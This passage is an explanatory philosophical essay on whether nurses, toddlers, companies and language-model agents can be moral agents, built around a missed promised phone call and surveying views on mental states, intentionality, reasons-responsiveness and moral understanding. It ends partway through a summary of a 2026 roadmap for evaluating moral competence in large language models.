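# Internal and external conditions of moral agency, and how they apply to animals, companies and AI systems

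## What is a moral agent, and which of its conditions are internal or external?

A moral agent is something that can do right or wrong and is, on most views, a candidate for moral responsibility. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. A storm that kills people is not a moral agent, and neither is a newborn baby that scratches its mother. Philosophers disagree about many cases in between, particularly animals, companies and AI systems. Some think moral agency depends on what goes on inside the agent, such as whether it understands what it is doing, what motivates it and what it feels. Others think it depends on the agent's standing among others, such as whether they expect things of it, blame it and listen when it explains itself.

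A woman in hospital is waiting for an operation. Someone promises to call her beforehand with her test results, but the call never comes. The promise could have come from a nurse, or from a three-year-old playing with the phone, who says "I'll ring you before your operation" because adults say that sort of thing into it. It could also have come from a hospital company, in a letter to its surgical patients, or from a language-model agent (an AI system built on a large language model that plans and acts through tools) that handles the hospital's calls. In all four cases the woman is left without her results, but it is much less clear that someone has wronged her in each case, or who.

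### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent must first be an agent. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that the philosopher Christian List defines an agent as something that represents the world as being a certain way, has motives for wanting it to be one way and not another, and can act on its surroundings in the light of both. Less demanding definitions require only goal-directed behaviour, and under some of them bacteria and simple learning programs qualify as agents, as Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*.

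A moral agent needs more than the ability to act, though people disagree about what else is required. Toddlers act, but Semler argues that they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. Free will isn't enough either, according to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), which takes it to consist of intentional agency, a choice between alternatives and causal control over the resulting action. Great apes plausibly meet all three conditions but largely lack the capacity for moral cognition, so on this account free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility.

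A moral patient is something that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Philosophers have traditionally assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient, but Semler's argument challenges this assumption. If something without consciousness could be a moral agent, and if only conscious beings can be moral patients, then something could wrong others without being able to be wronged itself.

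Legal standing is another separate matter. Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, a status that lets an entity hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties by one's own actions. Children have legal personhood but only some legal agency. A company has both, and it can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The woman may well be able to sue the hospital company over the missed call, but that doesn't establish whether the company did something morally wrong.

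### Duties, reasons and blame

The term "moral agent" is hard to define even after setting aside moral patients and legal persons. Semler quotes the philosopher Vinit Haksar, who defines moral agents as those "expected to meet the demands of morality" and then adds that they are accountable, have duties, and are subject to praise and blame. Gary Watson's definition centers on acting competently in moral matters, but also includes autonomy and accountability. Neither definition makes clear whether a moral agent must have all of these features.

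This matters because something can have some of these features without the others. Someone may have duties without being open to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* discusses a story by Susan Wolf in which an evil dictator raises his son JoJo, who grows up to be the same kind of sadist and is happy to be one. JoJo's torturing is wrong, but his upbringing left him unable to see that, and Wolf argues that it may therefore be unfair to hold him responsible. Someone may also act for moral reasons without being open to blame. A small child may bring a crying friend a toy because the friend is sad, which seems clearly to be a moral reason, but few people would blame her if she had gone on playing. And many people who blame a company for breaking its word would hesitate to say that the company itself, rather than its staff, ever acts for moral reasons.

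Semler settles on a demanding definition, on which a moral agent can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Behdadi, in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, uses a looser one, on which a moral agent can do right or wrong and people typically take it to be morally responsible. The looser definition is a better starting point because including "acts from moral reasons" in the definition assumes that something inside the agent is essential, which is the point in dispute.

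### Three kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" is also ambiguous. It can mean merely that someone caused an outcome, as when a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. It can also mean that someone has a duty. Moral responsibility, a third sense, concerns whether an agent is related to its action in a way that makes praise, blame or some similar response fitting. Many philosophers now think there is more than one kind of moral responsibility.

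David Shoemaker distinguished three kinds of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). Suppose the nurse didn't bother to call. Her omission is attributable to her if it reflects something about who she is, such as a settled carelessness about patients. She is answerable for it if it makes sense to ask her why she went home instead of calling. She is accountable for it if others can fairly blame or sanction her. Shoemaker later built a book on the distinction. In *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of that book, Talbert (2016) explains that each kind of responsibility tracks something different that people care about in one another. Attributability concerns character, and people typically respond with admiration or disdain. Answerability concerns the quality of someone's judgment, and people respond with approval or disapproval. Accountability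 concerns the regard someone shows for others, and people respond with gratitude or anger.

This is supported by cases in which people seem responsible in one way but not in another. On Shoemaker's account, a psychopath can deserve disdain for his cruelty, but anger that demands acknowledgement from him is not fitting, because he cannot take up his victim's point of view. It may not be fitting to criticize the judgment of an adult with a mild intellectual disability, but it can be fitting to demand that she feel what she has done to someone.

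Not everyone accepts the split. Smith (2012) defends a single unified account in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker under the same main title. Talbert doubts that blaming anger always demands an acknowledgement, because people stay angry at the dead. These are serious objections to the claim that there are three separate *kinds* of responsibility. They are weaker objections to asking three separate questions, which is what we need to do for unfamiliar candidates. For example, a language-model agent might produce a detailed explanation of why it made no call. Whether that makes it answerable is a separate question from whether anyone could fairly punish it.

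### Excuses and exemptions

Blame can be inappropriate because the agent has an excuse or because the agent is exempt. Suppose the nurse was on her way to the phone when another patient's heart stopped. She has an excuse, because the missed call shows no lack of concern for the woman, so resentment would be a mistake. But the woman can still demand better treatment from her, and blame would be appropriate if the nurse forgot again tomorrow for no reason. An exempt agent is not a proper target of blame at all. Most people would exempt the three-year-old without needing to find out what distracted him. The distinction goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay on reactive attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and guilt, and the usual labels for it come from Watson.

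The line between excuses and exemptions is not always sharp. Behdadi treats being under the influence of a psychotic drug as an excuse, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts people as exempt if they are seriously impaired even "for a time". The distinction is still essential for deciding who is a moral agent, because only a moral agent can have an excuse, while something with a standing exemption is not a moral agent. If a server failure stopped the language-model agent from calling, one might say that it had a good excuse, or that talk of excuses makes no more sense here than it would for a broken alarm clock.

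### Internal and external conditions

An internal condition of moral agency is a requirement on the agent's own capacities or states. The main candidates are understanding (of what one is doing and why it matters morally), motivation (being moved in the right way, perhaps by one's own motives) and emotion (guilt, empathy, or feeling anything at all). An external condition is a requirement on the agent's relations, social standing or history. The main candidates are participation in practices of praise and blame, recognition by others, and accountability. Accountability in this sense means that someone is actually in a position to call the agent to account and has some way of doing it. The word is also used for a kind of responsibility, which means that others could *fairly* blame or sanction the agent.

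In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), Gogoshin describes how the usual case against robots as moral agents cites both internal and external conditions. Robots supposedly lack inner features like consciousness, intentionality or empathy, and holding them to account supposedly makes no sense. Others think one kind of condition matters far more. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models, having the right capacities is secondary to occupying a position in a normative practice, a standing that humans confer. By contrast, Michael Zimmerman argues in *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community* (2016) that there is no significant truth in the popular idea that moral responsibility requires a moral community.

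Personal history is another kind of external condition, which concerns the agent's past rather than how others treat it now. In the best-known example, from Alfred Mele, Ann acquires her values in the normal way. Neuroscientists then manipulate Beth so that her values are identical to Ann's, and Beth endorses them on reflection. Mele thinks that only Ann truly governs herself, and so that the past matters even when present inner states are the same. Others accept that Beth is no less responsible than Ann, arguing that nobody fully controls where their values come from.

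Behdadi's names for the two broad approaches are "capacity-focused" and "practice-focused". On the capacity-focused view, something is a moral agent because it has certain features within itself, typically the ability to understand, reflect on and evaluate actions. On the practice-focused view, it is a moral agent because it participates in a moral responsibility practice, meaning a group's whole pattern of expecting, blaming, praising, excusing, apologising and forgiving. (Behdadi uses this to argue that dogs may qualify.)

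These views match the internal and external conditions only loosely. Behdadi grants that a participant must have certain capacities: to recognise norms, internalise them, react when others break them and respond intelligibly when others react. *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, Behdadi's doctoral thesis, defines moral agency as the *competence* to participate, and an agent could presumably keep that competence with nobody around to participate with. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether we have reason to blame someone because of what she is like inside, or whether her inner capacities matter only because she can't participate without them.

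### What a condition is for

Much confusion about moral agency arises because a condition can matter to it in three ways. A condition is constitutive if having it is part of being a moral agent, developmental if it helps moral agency develop, and evidential if it is evidence that something is a moral agent. A rough way to tell these apart is to imagine removing the condition and keeping everything else the same. If the thing would no longer be a moral agent, the condition is constitutive. If it would still be one but would have had to become one by another route, the condition is developmental. If the only change is that observers would be less sure, the condition is evidential.

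Disputes about moral agency often confuse what helps agency develop with what agency requires. The conference abstract *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* claims that empathy is involved in how humans develop moral sensitivity, then suggests that a capacity for shared embodied experience may be necessary for artificial moral agents. That inference needs the extra premise that there is no other way to become a moral agent. In Wolf's example, JoJo's upbringing leaves him with an incapacity. On her view, this incapacity, rather than the upbringing itself, undermines his responsibility, and the same incapacity from a different cause would undermine it just as much.

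Sceptics about moral agency in animals often conflate evidence of control or knowledge with what constitutes it. Behdadi describes them as assuming that conscious moral evaluation is critical because it "indicates and/or constitutes" control or knowledge. If conscious evaluation only indicates control, an animal or a machine that lacks it might show control in some other way, but no other evidence would be enough if conscious evaluation constitutes control.

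Some supporters of participation as a condition of moral agency also confuse what helps produce agency with what agency consists in. Parents who scold a three-year-old for breaking a promise may be helping to make him a moral agent, and some philosophers, notably Manuel Vargas, justify practices of blame partly because they cultivate agency in this way. That is a good reason to have the practices, but no reason to think that moral agency consists in taking part in them.

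### The broken promise, condition by condition

Here are the questions that each condition raises about the four promisers.

| Condition | Nurse | Three-year-old | Hospital company | Language-model agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Did she grasp what the results meant to someone facing surgery? | Does he know what a promise is? | Does the company understand anything that its staff don't? | Does it grasp why a missed call matters, or only which words usually come next? |
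| Motivation | Did she care about keeping her word, or only about avoiding complaints? | Did he intend anything beyond the game? | Can a policy or a budget amount to a motive? | Does it have aims of its own, or only its operator's? |
| Emotion | Would she feel guilty, and would it matter if she didn't? | Can he feel guilt yet, or just fear of a telling-off? | Can a company feel anything, and does it have to? | Does it feel anything when it apologises? |
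| Participation | Does she explain, apologise and hold others to their promises? | How much of this can he join in, beyond saying sorry when told to? | Is its apology a reply to the woman, or public relations? | Can it take up her complaint, and could it make one of its own? |
| Recognition | Do others treat her as owing the call? | Does anyone take his promise for a promise? | Does the woman blame the company, or people in it? | Does she see it as the promiser, or as the hospital's telephone? |
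| Accountability | Who can call her to account, and how? | Is there any fitting response besides teaching him? | Can a penalty reach the company, or only staff and owners? | Can anyone sanction it, or only the people who built and run it? |
| History | Did she come by her values in a normal way? | Has he had time to acquire any? | Are its former managers' decisions part of its own past? | Does training give it values of its own, or somebody else's? |

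All four might later say, "I'm sorry, I should have called." Someone who puts understanding or remorse first would treat the apology as at most evidence that the speaker has them, and as weaker evidence from a system that has learned from millions of human apologies than from a nurse. On a view that puts participation first, apologizing may itself be part of what makes the speaker a moral agent, if the apology comes at the right moment, to the right person and in reply to her complaint.

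## Does a moral agent need a mind, or only the right behaviour?

Suppose the nurse and the language-model agent each ring the woman the next day and apologise in the same words. Some philosophers think that only the nurse can have wronged her, because only the nurse has beliefs and intentions. Others think that the right kind of behaviour is enough, so a program could be a moral agent without a mind. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) call these the "standard" and "functionalist" views in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*. "Functionalist" is a little confusing here, since it also names a theory about what mental states are, and someone can hold that theory while insisting that moral agents need minds.

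### Actions and their mental causes

The best-known case for the standard view is Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006). It relies on a causal theory of action, which distinguishes actions from mere movements by their causes. The nurse's arm might move because a colleague bumps into her, or because she wants the woman to have her results and believes that picking up the phone will achieve this. Only the second movement is an action, and the belief and desire that cause it are also her reason for it.

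Johnson draws five conditions from this theory, which Behdadi and Munthe condense to four by merging the last two:

- The agent has an internal state made up of mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of these is an "intending to act".
- The agent does something outwardly, with its body.
- The internal state causes the outward event.
- The event has an effect in the world.
- The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

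Johnson thinks computers meet all of these requirements except having mental states. A computer's internal states cause it to change a screen or switch off a life-support machine, and this can harm someone. But she denies that those states are mental, and says that even if they were, they wouldn't include an intending to act.

To show why intending matters, Johnson imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about Mary. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. Johnson says that John formed an intending to act, which came from his freedom. She admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious", and it is the weakest part of her argument. Some computers are non-deterministic too, and she replies that we can't know whether they are non-deterministic in the way that matters morally. That seems like a reason to suspend judgment, yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents.

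Kenneth Himma's 2009 definition is more demanding. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025), Himma holds that a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and choose freely, and must know moral concepts and basic principles well enough to apply them. He also thinks that both capacities require consciousness. His definition excludes toddlers because they lack moral concepts. But a three-year-old who hits his sister to get her toy seems to meet all five of Johnson's conditions, so they work better as an account of which behaviour is open to moral evaluation than as a complete account of who is a moral agent.

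### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, leave mental states out altogether and propose three conditions for agency:

- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change state without a stimulus. Behdadi and Munthe prefer to call this "independence", because philosophers usually mean much more by autonomy.
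- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which it changes state.

An agent of this kind is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. In what they call "mind-less morality", Floridi and Sanders suggest setting a threshold on the agent's observable behaviour. The agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it.

Whether something meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions depends on the "level of abstraction" at which we consider it. Their *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004) defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables, where an observable is a variable with a fixed range of values and a stated meaning. For example, a taster might record a wine's colour, acidity and fruit, while a buyer records its maker, vintage and price. Both describe the same wine, but you can't learn its price from the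 taster's notes.

A machine that Donald Michie described in 1961 shows how this affects agency. It played noughts and crosses using about 300 matchboxes, one for each position, with coloured beads inside for the possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random to choose each move, removed beads after a loss and added some after a win or draw. Someone who watches a single game sees a machine that responds to its opponent but doesn't learn. Someone who watches a long series sees its way of choosing moves change until it stops losing, so it looks adaptable and therefore counts as an agent. But someone who opens the boxes finds one unchanging rule for drawing, adding and removing beads, so at this level the machine isn't adaptable. Floridi and Sanders say the same about learning software in general, which they consider an agent at a level that shows only its interactions with its environment,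 but not at a level that reveals its code.

This seems to make agency depend on how much the observer can see. If a neuroscientist found fixed rules by which the nurse's brain changes its connections, she presumably wouldn't stop being an agent. Some levels must therefore be better than others for deciding who is a moral agent, and we need a reason for choosing one. Choosing a level at which mental states don't appear, and then pointing out that the remaining conditions don't mention them, won't persuade Johnson. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, also uses levels of abstraction, but to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents.

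### Three machines, condition by condition

Three examples are an ordinary thermostat on the woman's ward, a spam filter that learns from her corrections, and the language-model agent that handles the hospital's calls.

| Condition | Thermostat | Learning spam filter | Language-model agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johnson: mental states, including an intending to act | No, on most views | No, on most views | Disputed; Johnson's answer is no |
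| Johnson: outward event | Switches the heating | Moves a message | Places a call |
| Johnson: internal state causes the event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Johnson: outward effect | The ward warms up | The message leaves the inbox | A phone rings |
| Johnson: effect on a moral patient | Yes, if someone is cold | Yes, if the message held her results | Yes |
| Himma: free, rational deliberation | No | No | Disputed |
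| Himma: grasp of moral concepts | No | No | Uses them fluently; grasp disputed |
| Floridi and Sanders: interactivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Floridi and Sanders: autonomy | No | Yes, if it updates itself overnight | Yes, it carries on between instructions |
| Floridi and Sanders: adaptability | No | Yes, judged by behaviour | Yes, if it keeps a memory; judged by behaviour |

Even a thermostat meets four of Johnson's five conditions, so the requirement of mental states is almost the only one that excludes machines. Floridi and Sanders instead exclude the thermostat because it only reacts and never learns.

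The clearest disagreement is over the spam filter. If it hides the email containing the woman's results, Floridi and Sanders can call it a moral agent that has done something evil. Johnson would call it a "moral entity", meaning that its design matters morally but it acts only together with the people who designed and use it. Most of us would side with Johnson, at least in that we wouldn't resent a spam filter. Floridi and Sanders can accept this because they separate morality from responsibility, so their moral agents needn't be responsible for anything. But if a moral agent is a candidate for responsibility, as most definitions have it, Floridi and Sanders's three conditions aren't enough. They do identify a source of good or harm that can act without anyone directing it at the time, and that is worth identifying even if "moral agent" is the wrong name for it.

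The language-model agent's adaptability is also in dispute. Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI falls short on these conditions, because systems like ChatGPT rely on static data, react to prompts and cannot modify their own behaviour. This reasonably describes a chatbot that forgets every conversation, but a current agent can work for hours on one instruction, discover that a phone number no longer works, look for another and leave itself a note to try the mobile first next time. The note can change what the agent does even though the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may stay the same, just as the beads changed how Michie's matchboxes played while their rule stayed the same.

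Formosa and colleagues also interpret the conditions more strictly than Floridi and Sanders do. They require an agent to engage with its surroundings through a body and pursue aims of its own, so they count a bacterium as a basic agent but not a language model. That may be a better theory of agency, but a system can fail to meet it and still meet Floridi and Sanders's original three conditions.

### Are a machine's intentions only borrowed?

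Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way mental states are about things, as a belief, hope or intention can be about a hospital. Johnson grants that computers have intentionality of a sort, since they are poised to respond to inputs in certain ways, but she says their designers put it there. She compares them to a landmine that kills a child years after a war. The mine explodes on its own, but the intentions of its designers and the soldiers who laid it explain why it was there and why it exploded. She thinks the same is true of a program that gets better at spreading computer worms with practice, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn".

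This is a good argument for holding people responsible when they release software they don't understand. It is less convincing as an argument about whose beliefs and intentions are at work. Suppose the hospital moves the woman's operation from Thursday to Tuesday, but the agent misreads the update and still plans to call her on Wednesday. Its designers have never heard of her and have no view about the date. The staff know the correct date. If anything here represents the operation as being on Thursday, it is a state of the agent, and it isn't a copy of a belief that its makers or users hold. There is nothing like this in a landmine. (Whether having a designer rules out moral agency for some other reason is a separate question.)

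In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) makes a stronger version of the claim that doesn't depend on the makers' intentions. He distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, where a state means something to the system that has it, from derived intentionality, where the meaning comes from outside interpreters. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only malfunctioning, because the number means nothing to the thermometer. Keshet would presumably say that the agent's record of "Thursday" is about Thursday only because people can read it that way.

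Functionalists about the mind reply that a state gets its content from its role, which includes what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what it leads the system to do. The agent's record makes it plan a call for Wednesday, and would do so even if no human ever looked at it, whereas the thermometer does nothing with its reading. This account may attribute beliefs to too many things, since a thermostat also acts on its reading. A functionalist could accept that the thermostat has a very simple belief, or could require a belief to combine with many other states and change in response to evidence. The agent meets that standard much better than the thermostat does, though how much better depends on the particular agent.

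Interpretationists reply differently, usually citing Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On their view, a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts and explains its behaviour well enough. Keshet objects that this tells us how to model a system, but not whether its beliefs mean anything to it. An interpretationist would ask what more there is to the nurse's beliefs. If there is nothing more, then there is no intrinsic kind of belief for the machine to lack. But many people will find it obvious that the nurse would believe what she does even if nobody could make sense of her.

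Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, thinks that many defenders of artificial moral agents concede too much when they say that a machine needs the right functional states but not a further, inner kind of intentional state. Gudmunsen replies that if there is such a further kind, it is plausibly necessary for moral agency, which would support the case made by people like Johnson. Gudmunsen thinks it is better to deny that there is a further kind. On this view, intentional states are functional states, moral agents must have them, and many artificial systems already do.

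Gudmunsen supports this by analogy with groups, since theories of collective agency commonly treat a group's intentions as functional states that others can suitably interpret as intentions. On this view, a moral agent does need a mind, in the sense of beliefs and intentions. Two systems could produce the same apologetic words even if only one had the internal states that make those words an apology for missing the call. Gudmunsen still denies that any existing machine is a moral agent, but on grounds that concern autonomy and moral reasons.

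### Sampling and choosing

Keshet also argues that language models don't choose what they do. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the system then typically draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, but Keshet argues that a model isn't the author of its answer just because it could have produced a different one by chance. To be responsible, he says, an agent must act for reasons, regard the action as its own and be committed to it. He argues that models that write out their reasoning or compare several answers don't choose either, because they select among answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score.

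He is right about randomness. If the nurse had tossed a coin to decide whether to call, the coin wouldn't have made her decision any freer. But this doesn't show that the agent makes no choices. Developers can turn the randomness off and have the model always take the most probable token, and that wouldn't settle whether it makes choices. If there is anything like choosing here, most of it happens before a token is drawn, in the computation that makes "call her now" likely and "call her on Wednesday" unlikely. Keshet calls this statistical selection. The nurse's decision would also look unfamiliar described as a list of neurons firing, but we wouldn't conclude that she didn't decide.

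Two of Keshet's supporting arguments are also weaker than they look. He argues against functionalism that equivalent input and output don't make a system's states meaningful to it. This is an objection to behaviourism, because functionalists, as Gudmunsen explains, also care about the internal state that produces the response. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict text, with sampling used only afterwards. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own attempts at a task and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Matching human text is therefore no longer the model's only training objective, though this doesn't show that the model is committed to anything.

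Keshet's case is strongest on commitment. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. It is hard to see how such a system could make a promise. An agent with a lasting memory is a harder case, because we can check whether saying "I'll call before your operation" affects what it does two days later when another task gets in the way, and whether it notices a missed call and tries to put things right. If it reliably does these things, it has something that works like a commitment. Keshet could still say that the commitment means nothing to the agent, but his argument would then rest on the claim about intrinsic meaning, with very little support from the facts about sampling.

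### Judging minds by behaviour

The woman can't observe the nurse's intentions either, so she infers them from what the nurse says and does. Floridi and Sanders use this point against mental-state conditions, which they think presuppose access to other minds that we can't count on in practice. Tollon (2019) likewise argues in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind* that requiring internal states runs into the problem of other minds. John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", as Gudmunsen describes it, holds that responsible moral agency requires only the right behavioural dispositions or some other functional equivalence.

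Behdadi and Munthe discuss a more cautious proposal by Johansson. She allows that moral agency may require beliefs, desires and perhaps even consciousness, but says we should treat anything that shows the usual signs of these *as if* it had them. Behdadi and Munthe point out that this could mean several things. Johansson might think that minds are distinct from their signs but that only the signs matter in practice, or that having a mind is nothing more than showing the signs. Or she might be giving practical advice while leaving open what minds are, which they consider the most charitable reading. Johnson objects that "as if" talk stretches the word "mental" and blurs what moral agency is. This is a fair objection to identifying minds with their signs, but not to the practical advice.

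Our reliance on behaviour to identify minds doesn't show that minds consist in behaviour. People could recognise gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, but the fool's gold they mistook for it still wasn't gold. Gudmunsen mentions a similar objection, that a concept can have conditions which are very hard or even impossible to verify. Johansson's proposal also weakens the case for changing the concept of moral agency, since we have less reason to drop the requirement of a mind if we can keep it and still identify moral agents as we do now.

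The argument does support a demand for consistency in how we treat people and machines. If a stranger's behaviour on the phone is enough for the woman to rely on the stranger's word, there should be some reason for not relying on a machine that behaves the same way. A good record of keeping its word may be all she needs to rely on it. Blame is different because it matters whether there was an intention behind the missed call. We would expect a system that learned from human writing to talk about its intentions whether or not it had any.

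We also have evidence about machines beyond their behaviour. Nobody can record every neuron in the nurse's brain while she decides whether to call, but a model's developers can record all its internal activity, alter part of it and see whether the plan to call changes. For a functionalist, this could be good evidence of whether the agent intends to call. Keshet would want to know whether the plan means anything to the agent itself, and it isn't clear what experiment could establish this for either the agent or the nurse.

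## What must a moral agent understand?

Even if the language-model agent did intend to call the woman, it might not be able to wrong her by failing to. A three-year-old has intentions too, but most people don't hold him to his promises, apparently because there is something about promises he doesn't understand yet. Philosophers disagree about how much a moral agent has to understand, and their requirements range from little more than having a few moral concepts to grasping moral life as a whole.

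### Moral concepts

Semler holds that having a concept is, roughly, being able to use it appropriately and accurately. A three-year-old can say "I promise", but if he says it about things that happened yesterday, or thinks a promise ends when he gets bored, he doesn't yet have the concept of a promise. On this account, a moral agent needs some sense of what belongs to morality, but it doesn't need a correct moral theory. Wrongness is an obvious concept for it to have, along with concepts used in moral reasoning, such as pain and equality.

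Saying the right thing in familiar sentences isn't enough to show understanding, so one further test is whether the speaker can recombine concepts. Under what philosophers call the generality constraint, someone who can think that the nurse promised the patient a call should also be able to think that the patient promised the nurse one. Another test is whether the speaker can tell moral norms from conventional ones. A ward manager can extend visiting hours by putting up a notice, but she can't make it all right to break promises to patients that way.

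In conversation, current language models pass both tests easily. Semler allows that some AI systems use moral concepts accurately but doesn't conclude that they have the concepts, since that may take more sophisticated use. This is a reasonable reservation, though it would help to know what a system would have to do differently. Having felt let down doesn't seem necessary. It may enrich someone's concept of a promise, but a person who has never touched sandpaper can still know what sandpaper is, and Semler thinks promises are similar. (Whether wrongness is a special case, because it depends on emotion, is a separate dispute.)

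A bigger problem is that an agent can have a concept without applying it. A chatbot might define "promise" correctly and still fail to notice that it made one earlier.

### Responding to moral reasons

A moral agent must therefore also be able to respond to moral reasons. Semler divides this into three abilities. The nurse has to notice what matters morally, treat it as a reason, and adjust what she does.

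For a nurse on a busy ward, noticing means picking out, from everything that is happening, that a particular woman is waiting for a call that someone promised her. The nurse might notice this by seeing the woman's face, reading the notes or hearing about it from a colleague, so an AI agent that can only read the notes could notice it too. A company can fail to notice something even when its staff, between them, know everything they need to. If one clerk knows about the promise and another knows that the operation has moved to Tuesday, nobody may realise that the call is now urgent.

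Semler follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in defining a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Semler imagines Aleks, who can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. Aleks could see that the injury is morally significant without treating it as a reason against the quick route. Similarly, an AI agent could label the woman's record "awaiting promised call" but then order its tasks only by how long each will take, so the label would have no effect. Conversely, someone may be firmly convinced that other people's pain is a reason to stop, but be bad at reading pain in their faces.

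Semler calls the ability to adjust "regulative control". The agent must be able to change its decisions in response to reasons, and would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. We can check this by changing the facts of the case. If the operation moves from Thursday to Tuesday, the call should move too. If the woman asks to hear her results in person, there should be no call. If she changes her surname, the call should stay the same. A nurse or a machine that passes enough checks like these is tracking the reasons for keeping the promise. Calling in time is not sufficient, since a nurse or a machine that rings every patient at noon regardless might always do so without tracking those reasons.

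Nobody responds to every moral reason, so moral agency plausibly requires only the ability to respond to them. A nurse who usually notices when patients are waiting can be blamed for failing to notice once, unless she has an excuse, but a three-year-old is exempt because the child couldn't have noticed.

### Understanding why

Semler also considers someone who recognises moral reasons, weighs them and acts on the result, but only by following a moral rulebook. A temp on the hospital's switchboard might do this with a manual that ranks promised calls above routine ones, and make the right calls with no idea why promises matter. Semler explains what is missing by using six abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills listed in 2009 as involved in understanding why something is so. The table applies them to the claim that it was wrong not to call the woman, where the reason is that she was relying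 on the promised call to prepare for her operation.

| Ability | The missed call |
| --- | --- |
| Follow someone else's explanation | A colleague says that the woman was counting on the call, and the nurse sees why that made it wrong to miss it. |
| Explain it in your own words | The nurse can explain this to a trainee without repeating her colleague's sentence. |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Hearing only that a patient was relying on a promised call that nobody made, she concludes that someone probably did wrong. |
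| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Hearing that staff told a man to wait by his phone for news of his wife and then forgot him, she concludes that this was probably wrong too. |
| Given the conclusion, supply the reason | Hearing only that it was wrong to miss the call, she points to the woman's reliance on it. |
| Given a similar conclusion, supply its reason | Hearing only that it was wrong to forget the man, she points to his reliance on what staff told him. |

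The ability to judge similar cases matters most, because someone could manage the rest partly by memorising. If the three-year-old's mother tells him that he did wrong because the lady was waiting for him to ring, he knows that it was wrong and why. He may follow her explanation and repeat it to his grandmother. But if he can't see that the same reason applies to the friend he promised to meet in the park, then on Hills's account he doesn't understand why it was wrong.

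The ability to explain things in one's own words is harder to defend as a condition of moral agency. A nurse who always keeps her word, and sees at once when a colleague has let a patient down, may be able to say only that "it isn't right". We would still blame her for missing a call. Language models have the opposite strengths and weaknesses, and explaining is one of the things they do best.

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, a reply to Hills, argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. On this view, Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-personal experience. A nurse might well learn something about promises by spending a night waiting for her own test results. But such experience may be only a developmental condition, one of several ways to acquire the ability.

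Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor require much more. In a 2020 definition that Semler quotes, they describe moral agents as understanding "the fabric of moral life" in a holistic, integrated and richly embodied way. Semler replies that most people probably don't understand morality this way. We often rely on intuitions, our moral judgments conflict, and even philosophers struggle to make their views consistent. If moral agency required an integrated grasp of morality, most of the people we blame every day would be exempt.

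Wallach and Vallor could answer that an embodied grasp is a practical skill that people can have without a coherent theory. The nurse, for example, may know from a silence on the phone that a patient is frightened. This is a fair answer for humans, but a body may likewise be only one way to acquire the skill.

Responsiveness to reasons therefore seems the most plausible requirement, and it involves some of Hills's abilities. Anyone who can adjust to moral reasons in unfamiliar situations is already drawing the right conclusions from similar reasons. The temp can't do this, and won't know what to do when something happens that isn't in the manual. Being able to explain oneself matters for answerability, but a moral agent could be bad at it.

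### Right answers and the reasons behind them

Understanding is hard to test because a system can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature* in February 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The difference matters if, for example, a model will help decide who receives an organ transplant. A record of good answers is reassuring if the next patient resembles the earlier ones, but competence would be better evidence that the model will handle a different kind of patient well.

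Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to measuring competence:

- **Models may remember the answers.** They have more or less memorised the internet, including the standard moral puzzles and what people have written about them. The proposed remedy is to write new questions that trip up a model that is guessing what we want to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.
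- **Moral relevance depends on context.** Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether the lie comes on a Monday or a Tuesday. Testers should therefore swap details in and out of each scenario, some morally relevant and some not. They should also vary the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.
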